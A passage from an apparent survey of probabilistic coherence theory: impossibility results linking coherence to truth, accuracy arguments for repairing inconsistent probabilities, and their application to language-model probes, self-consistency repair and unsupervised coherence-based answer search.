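| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 61% | 42% | 17% |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 65% | 42% | 15% |

Set B is more probable than set A when x is below 0.2, and less probable when x is above 0.2. If the sources are good, the main risk is that only one of them is wrong, and set A is more exposed to that. If the sources are poor, two of them could easily be wrong together, which is the main risk for set B. Set A is more likely to have all three claims false, but that would require all three sources to be wrong at once.

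A coherence measure scores the two sets using only the prior probabilities of their claims, so the scores don't depend on x. Any measure that scores A above B therefore ranks the less probable set higher whenever x is below 0.2, and any measure that scores B above A does the same whenever x is above 0.2. Relative overlap, for example, is 0.11 for A and 0.05 for B, so it ranks the sets wrongly when the sources are good (x below 0.2).

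Both sets have the same joint prior probability, 5%, so a difference in priors can't explain the reversal. Bovens and Hartmann show how to construct a rival to almost any set of n claims, where n is at least four. They choose a number k from 2 to n − 2, take some of the probability that exactly k claims are false, and move a third of it to k − 1 false claims and two thirds to k + 1. The new set has the same joint prior as the old one, and their posteriors cross at x = 0.5.

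With only two claims in each set and a fixed joint prior, the pair with the smaller chance of exactly one false claim is more probable at every x, so there are no reversals. Shogenji's ratio can still rank such pairs wrongly, although Bovens and Hartmann say that all existing measures rank them correctly. Suppose one pair has claims with probabilities of 50% and 10%, the other has two claims at 25% each, and both pairs have a joint probability of 10%. Shogenji's ratio is 2 for the unequal pair and 1.6 for the equal pair, but the equal pair is more probable at every x (74% to 69% at x = 0.1). Relative overlap ranks these two pairs correctly.

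### Ties and sets that nobody can compare

Bovens and Hartmann present their result as a clash between four ideas, each of which seems reasonable:

- Coherence belongs to whole sets of claims.
- It depends only on the claims' probabilities.
- It allows us to rank any two sets.
- A more coherent set deserves more confidence, other things being equal.

They compare this to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's preferences into one ranking satisfies a few modest conditions. They think the weakest of the four ideas is that we can rank any two sets by coherence. Symptoms pointing to one disease clearly fit together better than symptoms that rarely occur together, but in more complicated cases there may be no answer about which set is more coherent.

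A simulation by Hartmann and Trpin gives some support to this. They generated 10,000 random probability distributions for sets of each size and counted how often the groups of claims within a set were all positively correlated, all negatively correlated, or all independent. This happened 2,400 times with three claims, 227 with four, nine with five and never with six. Most large sets mix support and conflict, which makes it hard to have firm intuitions about them.

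Olsson points out a less drastic way to avoid refutation, which is to give sets A and B the same score. They refute only measures that score one above the other. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2006) makes the same suggestion. Someone who thinks that more coherence means more probability needn't think that equal coherence means equal probability, so they could call two sets equally coherent whenever the order of their posteriors depends on x.

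Giving two sets the same score whenever their posteriors cross has much worse consequences than it seems to. Suppose a set C has probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.60. Its posterior crosses B's at an x of about 0.09, so B and C must have the same score. A and B must also have the same score, and therefore so must A and C. But C is more probable than A at every x between 0 and 1, and it is more coherent by relative overlap. A measure that gives them the same score fails to distinguish sets that differ in the way it was meant to measure. Repeating the argument with other intermediate sets shows that all sets of three claims with the same joint prior must have the same score, provided none of their four probabilities is zero. Bovens and Hartmann's proposal avoids this problem because it treats sets whose posteriors cross as incomparable rather than equal, and A may still be comparable with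 C even if neither is comparable with B.

### Olsson's theorem

Bovens and Hartmann's main proof treats the witnesses' reliability, x, as fixed. Olsson objects that Lewis was interested in witnesses whose reliability is uncertain at first and becomes clearer as they speak. Bovens and Hartmann argue elsewhere that their result extends to such cases. Olsson's own theorem directly addresses witnesses of uncertain reliability, and it requires only two who say the same thing.

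Call the claim H and its prior probability h. Each witness, independently of the other, has a probability r of being perfectly reliable. An unreliable witness reports H with probability h, whether or not it is true. So a witness reports H with probability r + (1 − r)h if H is true and (1 − r)h if it is false. After both have reported it, Bayes' rule simplifies to:

P(H | both reports) = (h + r(1 − h))² ÷ (h + r²(1 − h))

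| Prior probability of the claim | Posterior, r = 0.05 | Posterior, r = 0.2 | Posterior, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 87% | 99% |
| 10% | 21% | 58% | 93% |
| 30% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| 50% | 55% | 69% | 90% |

In every column, the posterior falls and then rises as the claim's prior probability increases. Agreement on a very improbable claim is strong evidence that the witnesses are reliable, for the reason Lewis gave. A claim that was already probable needs little support from the witnesses to have a high posterior. The posterior is lowest at h = r ÷ (1 + r), which is about 5%, 17% and 33% for the three values of r.

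When two witnesses report the same claim, a coherence measure depends only on h, the claim's prior probability. A measure that scores agreement on a 10% claim higher than agreement on a 30% claim, as Shogenji's ratio does, favors the less probable claim when r, the probability that each witness is reliable, is 0.05. The 10% claim then has a probability of 21% after the reports, against 37% for the other. If a measure scores the 30% claim higher instead, as joint probability does, it favors the less probable claim when r is 0.5, since the 30% claim then reaches 89% and the 10% claim 93%.

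The same method works for any two priors below 50%, because a suitable r can put the lowest point below both or above both. A truth-conducive measure must therefore give all claims in that range the same score. If it gave a higher score to a claim with a prior of 50% or more, agreement on a sufficiently improbable claim would be a counterexample, since the improbable claim's posterior can be as close to 100% as we like. If it gave a lower score, the claim at the lowest point would be a counterexample when r is tiny, since its posterior would be close to zero. So the measure has to give every case of two agreeing witnesses the same score.

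Relative overlap is always 1 when witnesses agree completely. Olsson thinks this is a serious drawback, because the measure then can't distinguish an agreement that leaves a claim 21% probable from one that leaves it 99% probable. Meijs and Douven accept this drawback. They doubt that people have clear intuitions about which of two complete agreements is more coherent.

Bovens and Hartmann also disagree with Olsson about what a fair comparison should hold fixed. They would fix the joint prior, which here is h, and Olsson's counterexamples would then disappear. Olsson rejects this because fixing the prior limits the values that coherence can take. Meijs and Douven reply that Shogenji's ratio can still take infinitely many values when the joint prior is fixed. That is true in general, but when two witnesses report the same claim, the ratio is 1 ÷ h, so fixing h leaves only one value.

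### What "impossibility" rules out

The theorems show that if sources are independent, partially reliable and equally reliable, no informative score computed from the prior probabilities of the claims can rank sets of claims by their posterior probability whatever the reliability of the sources. This is a serious limitation, because people look to coherence mainly when they don't know how reliable their sources are.

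The theorems don't imply that coherence is useless, since agreement among independent, partially reliable witnesses can still make Smith's guilt almost certain. When x is known, the formula also shows which of two sets is more probable, without the need for a coherence score. A single counterexample refutes the claim that more coherent sets are *always* more probable, but it doesn't establish how often they are.

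The theorems also assume that coherence depends on what the reports say, not on who made them. Huemer questions this assumption, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving it up would mean abandoning one of the clearest intuitions about coherence.

### Holding other things fixed

Perhaps Bovens and Hartmann hold the wrong things fixed. Meijs and Douven compare three unrelated claims (this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, today is Thursday) with three that support one another (this bird is black, it is a crow, it has a lifelong mate). They show that the unrelated claims can be more probable at some levels of reliability, even when both sets have the same joint prior. For example, suppose each unrelated claim has a 50% chance of being true, so their joint prior is 12.5%. Suppose the claims about the bird have the same joint prior, with a 45% chance that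 exactly one is false, a 7.5% chance that exactly two are, and a 35% chance that all three are. At x = 0.1, the posterior is 75% for the unrelated claims and 73% for the claims about the bird.

Meijs and Douven suggest holding fixed the probability of each individual claim instead of the joint prior. Coherence would then rise with the joint probability. This works for two claims, because if the individual probabilities stay the same and the joint probability rises, the posterior rises at every x. They knew of no counterexample for larger sets, but said they couldn't prove there were none.

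In fact there are counterexamples with three claims. Suppose each claim in two sets has a probability of 50%:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Posterior at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting set | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 86% |
| Conflicting set | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 92% |

Any two claims make each other more probable in the supporting set and less probable in the conflicting set. The supporting set also has the higher joint probability, the higher relative overlap and the higher Shogenji ratio. Yet after the reports it is less probable than the conflicting set, because it is three times as likely to have exactly one false claim. So even when Meijs and Douven's condition holds, the more coherent set can be the less probable one.

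Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, adds a further condition under which the set that is more coherent by Shogenji's measure is also more probable given the reports. He holds fixed the reliability of the sources, the product of the individual probabilities and the probability of receiving the reports. Shogenji's ratio is then the joint prior divided by a constant. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the joint prior multiplied by another constant, so a higher ratio always means a higher posterior.

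The proof is correct, but its result depends mostly on the added condition. The probability of receiving the reports is pⁿ times the denominator of Bovens and Hartmann's formula, and the reversals happen because that denominator differs between sets. Sets A and B meet Schupbach's condition only at x = 0.2, where they are equally probable anyway. In practice, someone comparing two sets of reports can't ensure that both were equally likely to be received. Schupbach argues only that Bovens and Hartmann haven't shown their conditions to be the right ones, not that his own are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that anyone who keeps adding conditions risks making coherence truth-conducive by definition.

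### Coherence as a rule of thumb

Another response is to accept the theorems and claim only that more coherent sets are usually more probable. *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (Angere 2007) argues that coherence can indicate probability without being an infallible sign of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angere's computer simulations found that for almost all the established measures, most cases of higher coherence were also cases of higher probability. Some measures did better than others. But *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere 2008) found that when people know very little, all the measures, including the plain joint prior, are about equally good. In that situation it is hard to see what a more elaborate measure adds.

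Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence can distinguish sets in which every claim is true from sets that contain a falsehood. Their program created possible worlds, gave them random probabilities and picked one as the actual world. It then generated between two and seven claims, each true in some of the worlds, and calculated how coherent they were. Hartmann and Trpin kept the claims' joint prior probability the same within each comparison, so that a measure's success couldn't be due only to some sets being more probable to begin with.

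They scored each measure by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen true set above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The four versions of relative overlap they tested averaged between roughly 0.56 and 0.72. Their own measure was among the best and scored about the same as the one that needs billions of calculations for large sets. These measures did better than guessing, but they are far from reliable.

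The simulation's setup also strongly favored coherence. For every claim, the program generated a piece of evidence that was true in the actual world and made the claim more probable. Hartmann and Trpin added this evidence because fairy tales are coherent too, and they limit their conclusion to claims that true evidence supports. The result therefore depends on the evidence to connect the claims to the truth. The program also drew its sets at random, so its success rate may not apply when someone searches through many possible sets and keeps the most coherent one.

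### Coherence as evidence about the sources

Perhaps coherence tells us more about the sources than about the claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Olsson and Schubert found in 2007 that for some measures, more coherence does mean a higher probability that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case. Olsson's two witnesses show how this can happen. After they agree, the probability that a given witness is reliable is:

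r(h + r(1 − h)) ÷ (h + r²(1 − h))

If r is 0.2, the probability that a given witness is reliable is 84% when they agree on a claim with a prior of 1%, 41% when the prior is 10%, 27% when it is 30% and 23% when it is 50%. It falls steadily as the prior h rises, and so does Shogenji's ratio. Agreement on a less probable claim is therefore always better evidence that the witnesses are reliable, even though it isn't always better evidence for the claim itself. This is because an unreliable witness can still happen to report something true, which is more likely when the claim was probable anyway.

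This doesn't hold in general. Schubert proved in 2012 that no measure of coherence always goes with the reliability of the sources.

In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche defends a much weaker connection between coherence and truth. Suppose we know only that someone believes a certain claim. Roche argues that the claim becomes more probable if we then learn that the person's whole system of beliefs is coherent. He reasons that if the claim is true, it is more likely that all the person's beliefs are true. True beliefs can't contradict one another, so the system is also more likely to be consistent, and a coherent system has to be consistent. The truth of the claim therefore makes coherence more likely, and since probabilistic support always works in both directions, coherence makes the claim more likely to be true.

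In Roche's numerical example, coherence raises the probability of the claim from 28% to 50%, but logical consistency alone raises it just as much. In a second example, coherence does slightly better than consistency, at 50% against 48%. Roche says that coherentists shouldn't take much comfort from this. Many other properties pass the same test, including being a consistent system with a prime number of beliefs, and nothing guarantees that the final probability will be high.

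His argument also needs an assumption that he calls plausible but doesn't prove. Among people who have at least one false belief, those who are right about this particular claim must be at least as likely to be consistent as the rest. This assumption could easily fail for people who have adopted a whole mythology. Their false beliefs fit together because they come from the same story, and a true belief may contradict them.

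## Proofs about repairing probabilities that break the rules

The proofs about witnesses help only if the witnesses are at least slightly reliable and err independently. A stronger result supports probabilistic consistency and needs neither condition. If a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them is closer to the truth, whatever the truth turns out to be. Bruno de Finetti proved this for squared error, and in 1998 James Joyce built on this to argue that rational people's degrees of belief obey the rules.

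Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. These add up to 1.2, so the forecaster takes 0.1 off each. A forecast's score is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one).

| Rain, no rain | Total squared error if it rains | Total squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 (original) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
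| 0.6, 0.4 (repaired) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.805 |

The repaired forecast is better in both cases, and the forecaster can make the repair without looking at the sky.

### Why the nearest consistent point is always better

We can plot the forecast as a point in a square, with the probability of rain along the bottom and the probability of no rain up the side. The consistent forecasts are the points on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The ends of that diagonal represent the two possible outcomes, since a perfect forecaster would give (1, 0) if it were going to rain and (0, 1) if it were not.

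The point on the diagonal nearest to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), and the line between them meets the diagonal at a right angle. The original forecast, the repaired forecast and the truth are therefore the corners of a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem:

error before = error after + squared distance moved

If it rains, the original forecast's squared error is 0.34 and the repaired forecast's is 0.32. If it doesn't rain, the errors are 0.74 and 0.72. The repair reduces the error by 0.02 either way, and no other forecast guarantees a larger reduction.

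The argument is the same with more claims, though there are more dimensions. Each possible state of the world is a point made of 0s and 1s, and the consistent sets of probabilities are the weighted averages of those points. When the angle is wider than a right angle, the error falls by more than the squared distance. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that George Eliot wrote more than six novels, but only 0.3 to the claim that she wrote more than five. The nearest consistent pair is 0.4 and 0.4. Moving to it reduces the error by 0.22 if she wrote exactly six novels, and by 0.02, the squared distance, otherwise.

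The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the modern version of the theorem, which covers every continuous and strictly proper scoring rule for probabilities. A scoring rule is strictly proper if someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely expects to do best by reporting exactly 70%. Absolute error (the gap without squaring it) isn't proper, because that person would expect to do best by reporting 100%. The theorem fails for absolute error. Under absolute error, the repaired forecast scores the same as the original, 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't, and no consistent forecast is better in both cases.

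The second half of the theorem is that if a set of probabilities is consistent, no other set is better in every possible case. This holds even for consistent sets that are badly wrong. If a model gives 99% to Sydney being the capital of Australia and 1% to its not being the capital, those probabilities are already consistent, so there is nothing to repair.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guaranteed gain is proportional to the square of the inconsistency. If the forecaster had said 0.7 and 0.32, the repair would give 0.69 and 0.31 and reduce the error by only 0.0002. Repairing a nearly consistent model's probabilities therefore barely reduces its error, even if the model is very inaccurate.

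The guarantee also covers only the total error, not the error on each claim. If it rains, lowering the probability of rain from 0.7 to 0.6 made that probability less accurate, and the total error fell only because the other probability improved by more. The repair doesn't change which claim is more probable, because it moves both probabilities by the same amount. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question by picking the more probable side therefore gives the same answer after the repair and is right just as often.

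The most important limit for training is that the guarantee covers only the nearest consistent forecast and a small range around it. The forecast of 0.95 and 0.05 is consistent, but if it doesn't rain, its error is more than twice the original's. Only consistent forecasts that put rain between about 58.8% and 60.8% beat the original in both cases. A training process that rewards consistency and may end up at any consistent forecast has no such guarantee. Neither does one that only partly reduces inconsistency, unless it moves the forecast in the right direction. Going halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, reduces the error whether or not it rains. Going to 0.9 and 0.15 also brings the sum closer to 1, but it roughly doubles the error if it stays dry.

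Even the nearest consistent forecast may not be the best one to adopt. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and who gives heads 0.7 and tails 0.6. The nearest consistent forecast is 0.55 and 0.45, which changes the one number that had good evidence behind it. Keeping the 0.7 and cutting the 0.6 to 0.3 would be more sensible. That pair isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than the original, since its error is larger if the coin lands tails, but its expected error is 0.42, compared with 0.465 for the nearest consistent forecast. The standard repair treats every number as equally trustworthy, so it is a poor choice for anyone who knows which numbers to trust.

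The best repair also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.99 and its negation 0.5. Under squared error, the repaired pair is 0.745 and 0.255. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, it is about 0.91 and 0.09. This second pair is guaranteed a better logarithmic score than the original, but if the claim is false, it raises the squared error from 1.23 to 1.65. Aaron Bronfman objected to the philosophical argument on these grounds. If the best repair differs between reasonable scoring rules, and each repair could do worse under another rule, it may be rational to keep the original probabilities. The objection isn't decisive in this example, because 0.745 and 0.255 scores better than the original pair under both rules.

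The theorem also assumes that the probabilities don't affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who makes a claim true if a person gives it a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.1, but false if the person has any other probabilities and thinks the claim more likely than not. Repairing those numbers to 0.85 and 0.15 would make the claim false and raise the error from 0.05 to about 1.45. Ordinary forecasts rarely affect what they predict, though a published forecast that a bank will fail might.

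### Distance as a measure of inconsistency

Since the guaranteed gain depends on how far the probabilities have to move, that distance is a natural measure of how inconsistent they are. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define inconsistency as the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest consistent set, and they allow several notions of distance. If the distance comes from a proper score, a theorem by Predd and colleagues shows that the nearest consistent set improves that score by at least the distance in every possible case. The measure is then the minimum accuracy lost by keeping the stated probabilities.

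An older approach measures incoherence using bets. Someone who assigns probability 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they pay $1.20 and get back one dollar whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares measures of both kinds and recommends one based on Dutch books and a corresponding one based on distance.

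A low distance from consistency can be a matter of luck. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that someone with inconsistent probabilities can become more inconsistent by updating with Bayes' rule, depending on what they learn. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a cloudy day 0.2, a cloudy wet day 0.1 and a cloudy dry day 0.15. The last two should add up to 0.2, but their sum is 0.05 too high. If the day turns out cloudy, the forecaster divides both by 0.2 and gets 0.5 for wet and 0.75 for dry, which is 0.25 more than the 1 they should add up to. If the day turns out clear, and the forecaster's probabilities for clear days were consistent, no inconsistency remains.

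*Accuracy and Coherence*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), argues that after a point, changes in reasoning that make judgments more accurate often make them less coherent. This is compatible with the theorem, which compares an inconsistent set of probabilities with its own repair, not one forecaster with another. For example, a model that gives a true claim 0.95 and its negation 0.1 is inconsistent, but its error on the pair is only 0.0125, compared with 0.5 for a consistent model that answers 0.5 to everything.

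Hess and Levine propose using their measure to find out what a language model believes. They build on a method by Burns and colleagues, which trains a probe (a small function that turns the model's internal activity into a probability) without any labels. The probe gives one probability to a claim and another to its negation, and training minimises:

(sum of the two probabilities − 1)² + (the smaller probability)²

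The first term is twice the squared-error measure of inconsistency. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Hess and Levine suggest adding more probes, rewordings and related claims, so that a probe must also give consistent probabilities to "rain or wind" and "rain and wind". They say that if the distance stays large, the model may have no beliefs about those claims, or the probes may have failed to find those beliefs.

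Because of the second term, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the probe. Lower scores are better on this formula, and the repaired forecast of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.16, while a forecast of 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.0025. The reverse forecast, 0.05 and 0.95, also scores 0.0025. Training therefore favours a confident answer over the safe repair, and the formula gives the same score whether that confident answer is right or wrong.

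### Yes-or-no labels

The guarantee doesn't fully extend to logical consistency. Suppose that believing a truth earns 1 point, believing a falsehood costs 2, and having no opinion scores 0. Someone who believes two claims that can't both be true scores −1 at best, so having no opinion on either would certainly score higher. This is a small version of the theorem for plain beliefs.

The argument fails for larger sets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a lottery. Suppose exactly one of 100 tickets will win, and each is labeled "will lose". Ninety-nine of the labels are true, but the set is inconsistent because one ticket must win. A logically consistent set has to label one ticket the winner. If that ticket is chosen by guessing, all 100 labels are right 1% of the time and 98 are right the rest of the time, an average of 98.02. Making labels logically consistent can therefore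 lower the share that are right.

### Repairing a whole model

In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) apply the same geometry to entire language models. They call a model coherent if it gives its possible answers the same probabilities whenever two prompts should have the same answer, such as an active sentence and its passive form. This is close to self-agreement, but it compares answers across rewordings of a prompt instead of repetitions. A model that answers at random can meet this definition if its probabilities are the same under each wording.

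They start with an existing model and look for the coherent model nearest to it. Suppose two wordings of a yes-or-no question are equally common, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other. Under squared error, the nearest coherent model gives "yes" 0.7 under both. If "yes" is right, the average squared error on "yes" falls from 0.13 to 0.09. If "no" is right, it falls from 0.53 to 0.49. The gain is again the squared distance moved, 0.2² = 0.04.

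Their general guarantee is:

distance from the ideal model after ≤ distance before − distance moved

The guarantee holds for a large family of distances called Bregman divergences, which includes squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With KL divergence, it means the average logarithmic penalty on the right answers can't rise.

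Mohri and colleagues also describe a two-step method. It first finds the nearest numbers that agree across the wordings, without requiring them to add up to 1, and then finds the nearest genuine probabilities. With KL divergence, the first step gives "yes" √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67, and "no" √(0.1 × 0.5), or 0.22. The second step scales these up to 0.75 and 0.25. For most distances in common use, this produces the same model as imposing both requirements at once. The two-step method is mainly useful for proofs, because it lets one calculate a minimum gain from how much the original answers differ between wordings.

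These results rest on assumptions that are easy to state but hard to meet:

- The ideal model must itself be coherent, so the rewordings must really leave the right answer unchanged. In the rain example, logic ensures that the truth is on the diagonal. Here someone has to choose the rewordings correctly. If the ideal model isn't quite coherent, improvement under squared error is still certain as long as its squared distance from the nearest coherent model is less than a quarter of the squared distance that the repair moved the original.
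- The permitted models must include the ideal one and form a convex set, which means that blending the outputs of any two of them gives another permitted model. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally form such a set.
- Someone must actually find the nearest coherent model. If they work from a sample of prompts, the model they find may be closer to the original on that sample but further from the ideal.

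Even if all of this holds, the repaired model may give fewer right answers. Suppose that before the repair, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.1 under the other, and picks it only under the first. The repair changes both probabilities to 0.35. This lowers the average squared error from 0.485 to 0.4225, but the model now picks the wrong answer under both wordings.

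Someone who doesn't know which distance matters might consider a family of distances and choose the coherent model that minimizes the largest distance from the original. Mohri and colleagues prove that this worst-case approach doesn't guarantee a model closer to the ideal by every distance in the family. In their counterexample, the original model always gives answer 1 under one wording and answer 2 under the other, and the ideal model always gives answer 2. The worst-case approach splits the probability evenly between the two answers. One distance puts a heavy weight on the probability of answer 1 under the first wording, where the original was wrong, and the other puts it on answer 2 under the second wording, where the original was right. With a weight of 13, the distance from the ideal falls from 7 to 2 by the first measure but rises from 1 to 2 by the second. A weighted average of the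 original answers does improve on the original by many distances at once, including squared distance and KL divergence, if that average is among the permitted models.

Mohri and colleagues also analyse a version closer to ordinary training. It penalises disagreement between wordings instead of forbidding it, and it also penalises moving away from the original model. The second penalty is essential because the model could otherwise reach agreement by giving the same wrong answer to everything.

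### Whether a text predictor should be accurate

The theorem is about numbers, so it applies to any probabilities that someone reads as estimates of whether claims are true. It is less clear that inconsistent estimates are a fault in a model trained only to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational things, which fall short of standards that apply to them, from arational things, such as toasters, to which no such standards apply. On their account, the standard that applies to a pretrained model is how well it predicts its training text.

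Suppose that people in the training text answer "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether a certain medicine works, and 55% of the time when asked whether it is useless. A model that gives "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55 predicts the text perfectly. As predictions about text, these numbers don't break the rules of probability, because "yes" could follow both questions. Repairing them to 0.525 and 0.475, so that they add up to 1, makes them worse predictions of the text but better estimates of whether the medicine works, assuming that it either works or is useless.

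So the accuracy argument doesn't show that a pretrained model should be consistent by its own standard. But it does give anyone who uses the model's outputs as probabilities about the world a reason to make them consistent, which they can do after the model has answered.

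## A theory of why language models can improve by making their answers fit together

The repair theorems can reduce a model's error only where its probabilities break a rule, and they don't explain how a model could learn to solve more maths problems without seeing any correct answers. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained model already contains a lot of information about which answers belong together, and that searching for the answers it finds most probable as a set can bring that information out. Their explanation requires the pretrained model to give the true answers a fairly high probability, whereas Mohri and colleagues' guarantee, which *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies to final answers, requires the ideal model to answer paraphrases alike.

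### Coherence as compression

Suppose a model has to give one answer to each question on a list. Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of the whole set of answers as:

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an answer after seeing the earlier questions and their answers. By the chain rule, the terms add up to log₂ P(a₁, …, aₙ), whatever the order of the questions. "Joint log-probability" is a clearer name for this sum, because it differs from both mutual support and mutual predictability. The sum is never above zero, and a higher value means a more probable set of answers.

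The same number measures how far someone could compress the answers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an example in which Alice wants to send Bob labels for items he already has. She encodes each label using the probability that a model gives it after training on the earlier labels. Bob has already decoded those labels, so he can train the same model and decode the next one. A label with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. Ten labels that follow no pattern, each with a probability of 50%, take ten bits. If the model learns a rule after the first two labels and gives each of the other eight a probability of 90%, the ten labels take about 3.2 bits.

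The negative joint log-probability is therefore the length of the answers' shortest description under the model, so the most coherent answers are the most compressible. The hope is that true answers compress well because they follow from shared rules. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether this kind of reasoning, a form of Occam's razor, works for very large neural networks.

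A language model can take earlier answers into account by reading them in its prompt or by training on them. In both cases the order of the answers makes some difference, so the chain rule holds only approximately. Qiu and colleagues have no bound on the approximation error.

### Mayo on everything

Their main example concerns the sauces that people put on burgers and fries. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the possible pairs:

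| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is the least likely choice for each food, at 30% compared with 35% for each alternative. But mayo on both has a joint log-probability of −1.74, which is higher than the −2.51 for mustard with ketchup. So the most coherent pair is made up of answers the model would not have chosen one at a time.

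Now suppose the table gives the correct probabilities for a particular customer's choices. Guessing mayo twice has the best chance of being right about both foods, 30% against 17.5%. But guessing mustard and ketchup gets a larger share of answers right on average, 35% against 30%. Qiu and colleagues measure success by average accuracy, so even with correct probabilities, the most coherent set of answers isn't always the best by their standard.

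Their objective is the logarithm of joint probability, which Olsson rejected as a measure of coherence because it doesn't distinguish full agreement from partial agreement. That matters less here, since the search compares rival answers to the same questions. But answers can also score well without supporting one another, because the joint probability of two answers is the product of their individual probabilities and Shogenji's ratio. Mayo on both foods scores highest because its ratio is 3.3, compared with 1.4 for mustard with ketchup. If the questions are unrelated, the ratio is 1 for every pair, and the most coherent set is just the most probable answer to each question. Any advantage over answering one question at a time therefore has to come from the ratio.

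### Searching for the most coherent set

A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, too many to check. Qiu and colleagues use a standard method called Gibbs sampling. It starts with any set of answers, then repeatedly picks a question at random, hides its answer and has the model draw a new one given all the others. Raising the model's probabilities to a power β and rescaling them makes probable answers more likely when β is above 1. In the long run, the search visits each set in proportion to its joint probability raised to the power β. In the sauces example, it spends 30% of its time on the mayo pair if β is 1 and 68% if β is 4.

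This works only if the search can reach every set. With the zeros in the table, a search that starts from mustard and ketchup never finds mayo. Suppose we replace each zero with 0.001 and lower the four 0.175s to match. With ketchup on the fries, a new draw for the burger then gives mayo about 0.3% of the time if β is 1, but less than once in a billion draws if β is 4. Raising β therefore favors the best set more strongly but also makes it harder to reach. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find the best set quickly.

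### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM

Three existing methods resemble this search to different degrees. One is debate, in which copies of a model argue for and against a claim and revise their arguments in response to each other. Qiu and colleagues treat debate as their algorithm applied to two questions, "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?", and call the match exact. It is exact if the debaters take turns, but in the paper's pseudocode both speak at once, each replying to the other's previous speech. The two speeches in a round then belong to separate chains of replies and become independent in the long run. In the sauce example, this method would produce the mayo pair about 9% of the time instead of 30%. Even when the debaters take turns, the objective covers only their arguments and does not include a verdict on who is right.

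Simple bootstrapping answers the questions one at a time, with all earlier answers as context, and never revises an answer. It matches the target distribution exactly when β is 1 and approximately when β is close to 1. At high β it can fail badly. For example, it would start with the most popular burger sauce, mustard or "other", and could then never reach the mayo pair.

ICM is a variant that predicts each answer from all the others, while the joint log-probability uses only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two objectives nearly coincide when there are many loosely connected questions, because a few more answers then hardly change any prediction. They can differ a lot for a small, tightly connected set. Suppose the mayo pair had a probability of only 1%, with the rest spread evenly over the other four pairs. Its joint log-probability would fall to −6.6, compared with −2.0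 for each rival. But each mayo answer would still predict the other perfectly, so the pair would keep the highest possible mutual predictability, 0, compared with −2 for each rival. Mutual predictability can therefore favor a far-fetched story whose parts imply one another.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees require some labelled data. Suppose someone knows the right answers to N questions picked at random, and a set of answers to all the questions has a description of L bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every set of answers at once:

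|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on labelled questions| ≤ √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) ÷ 2N)

Few sets of answers have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them matches the labels by luck. With 1,000 labels and a δ of 5%, accuracy on the labels and accuracy on all the answers differ by at most 11 percentage points for a 10-bit set and 32 points for a 100-bit set. Answers with a short description can still be wrong. Marking every claim "false" takes very few bits to describe, but if it gets half the labels right, the bound implies that it gets about half of all the answers right.

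Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the set with the highest accuracy on the labels minus the square root above. If the true answers take L* bits, the chosen set's accuracy is then at least:

1 − √((4L* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) ÷ N)

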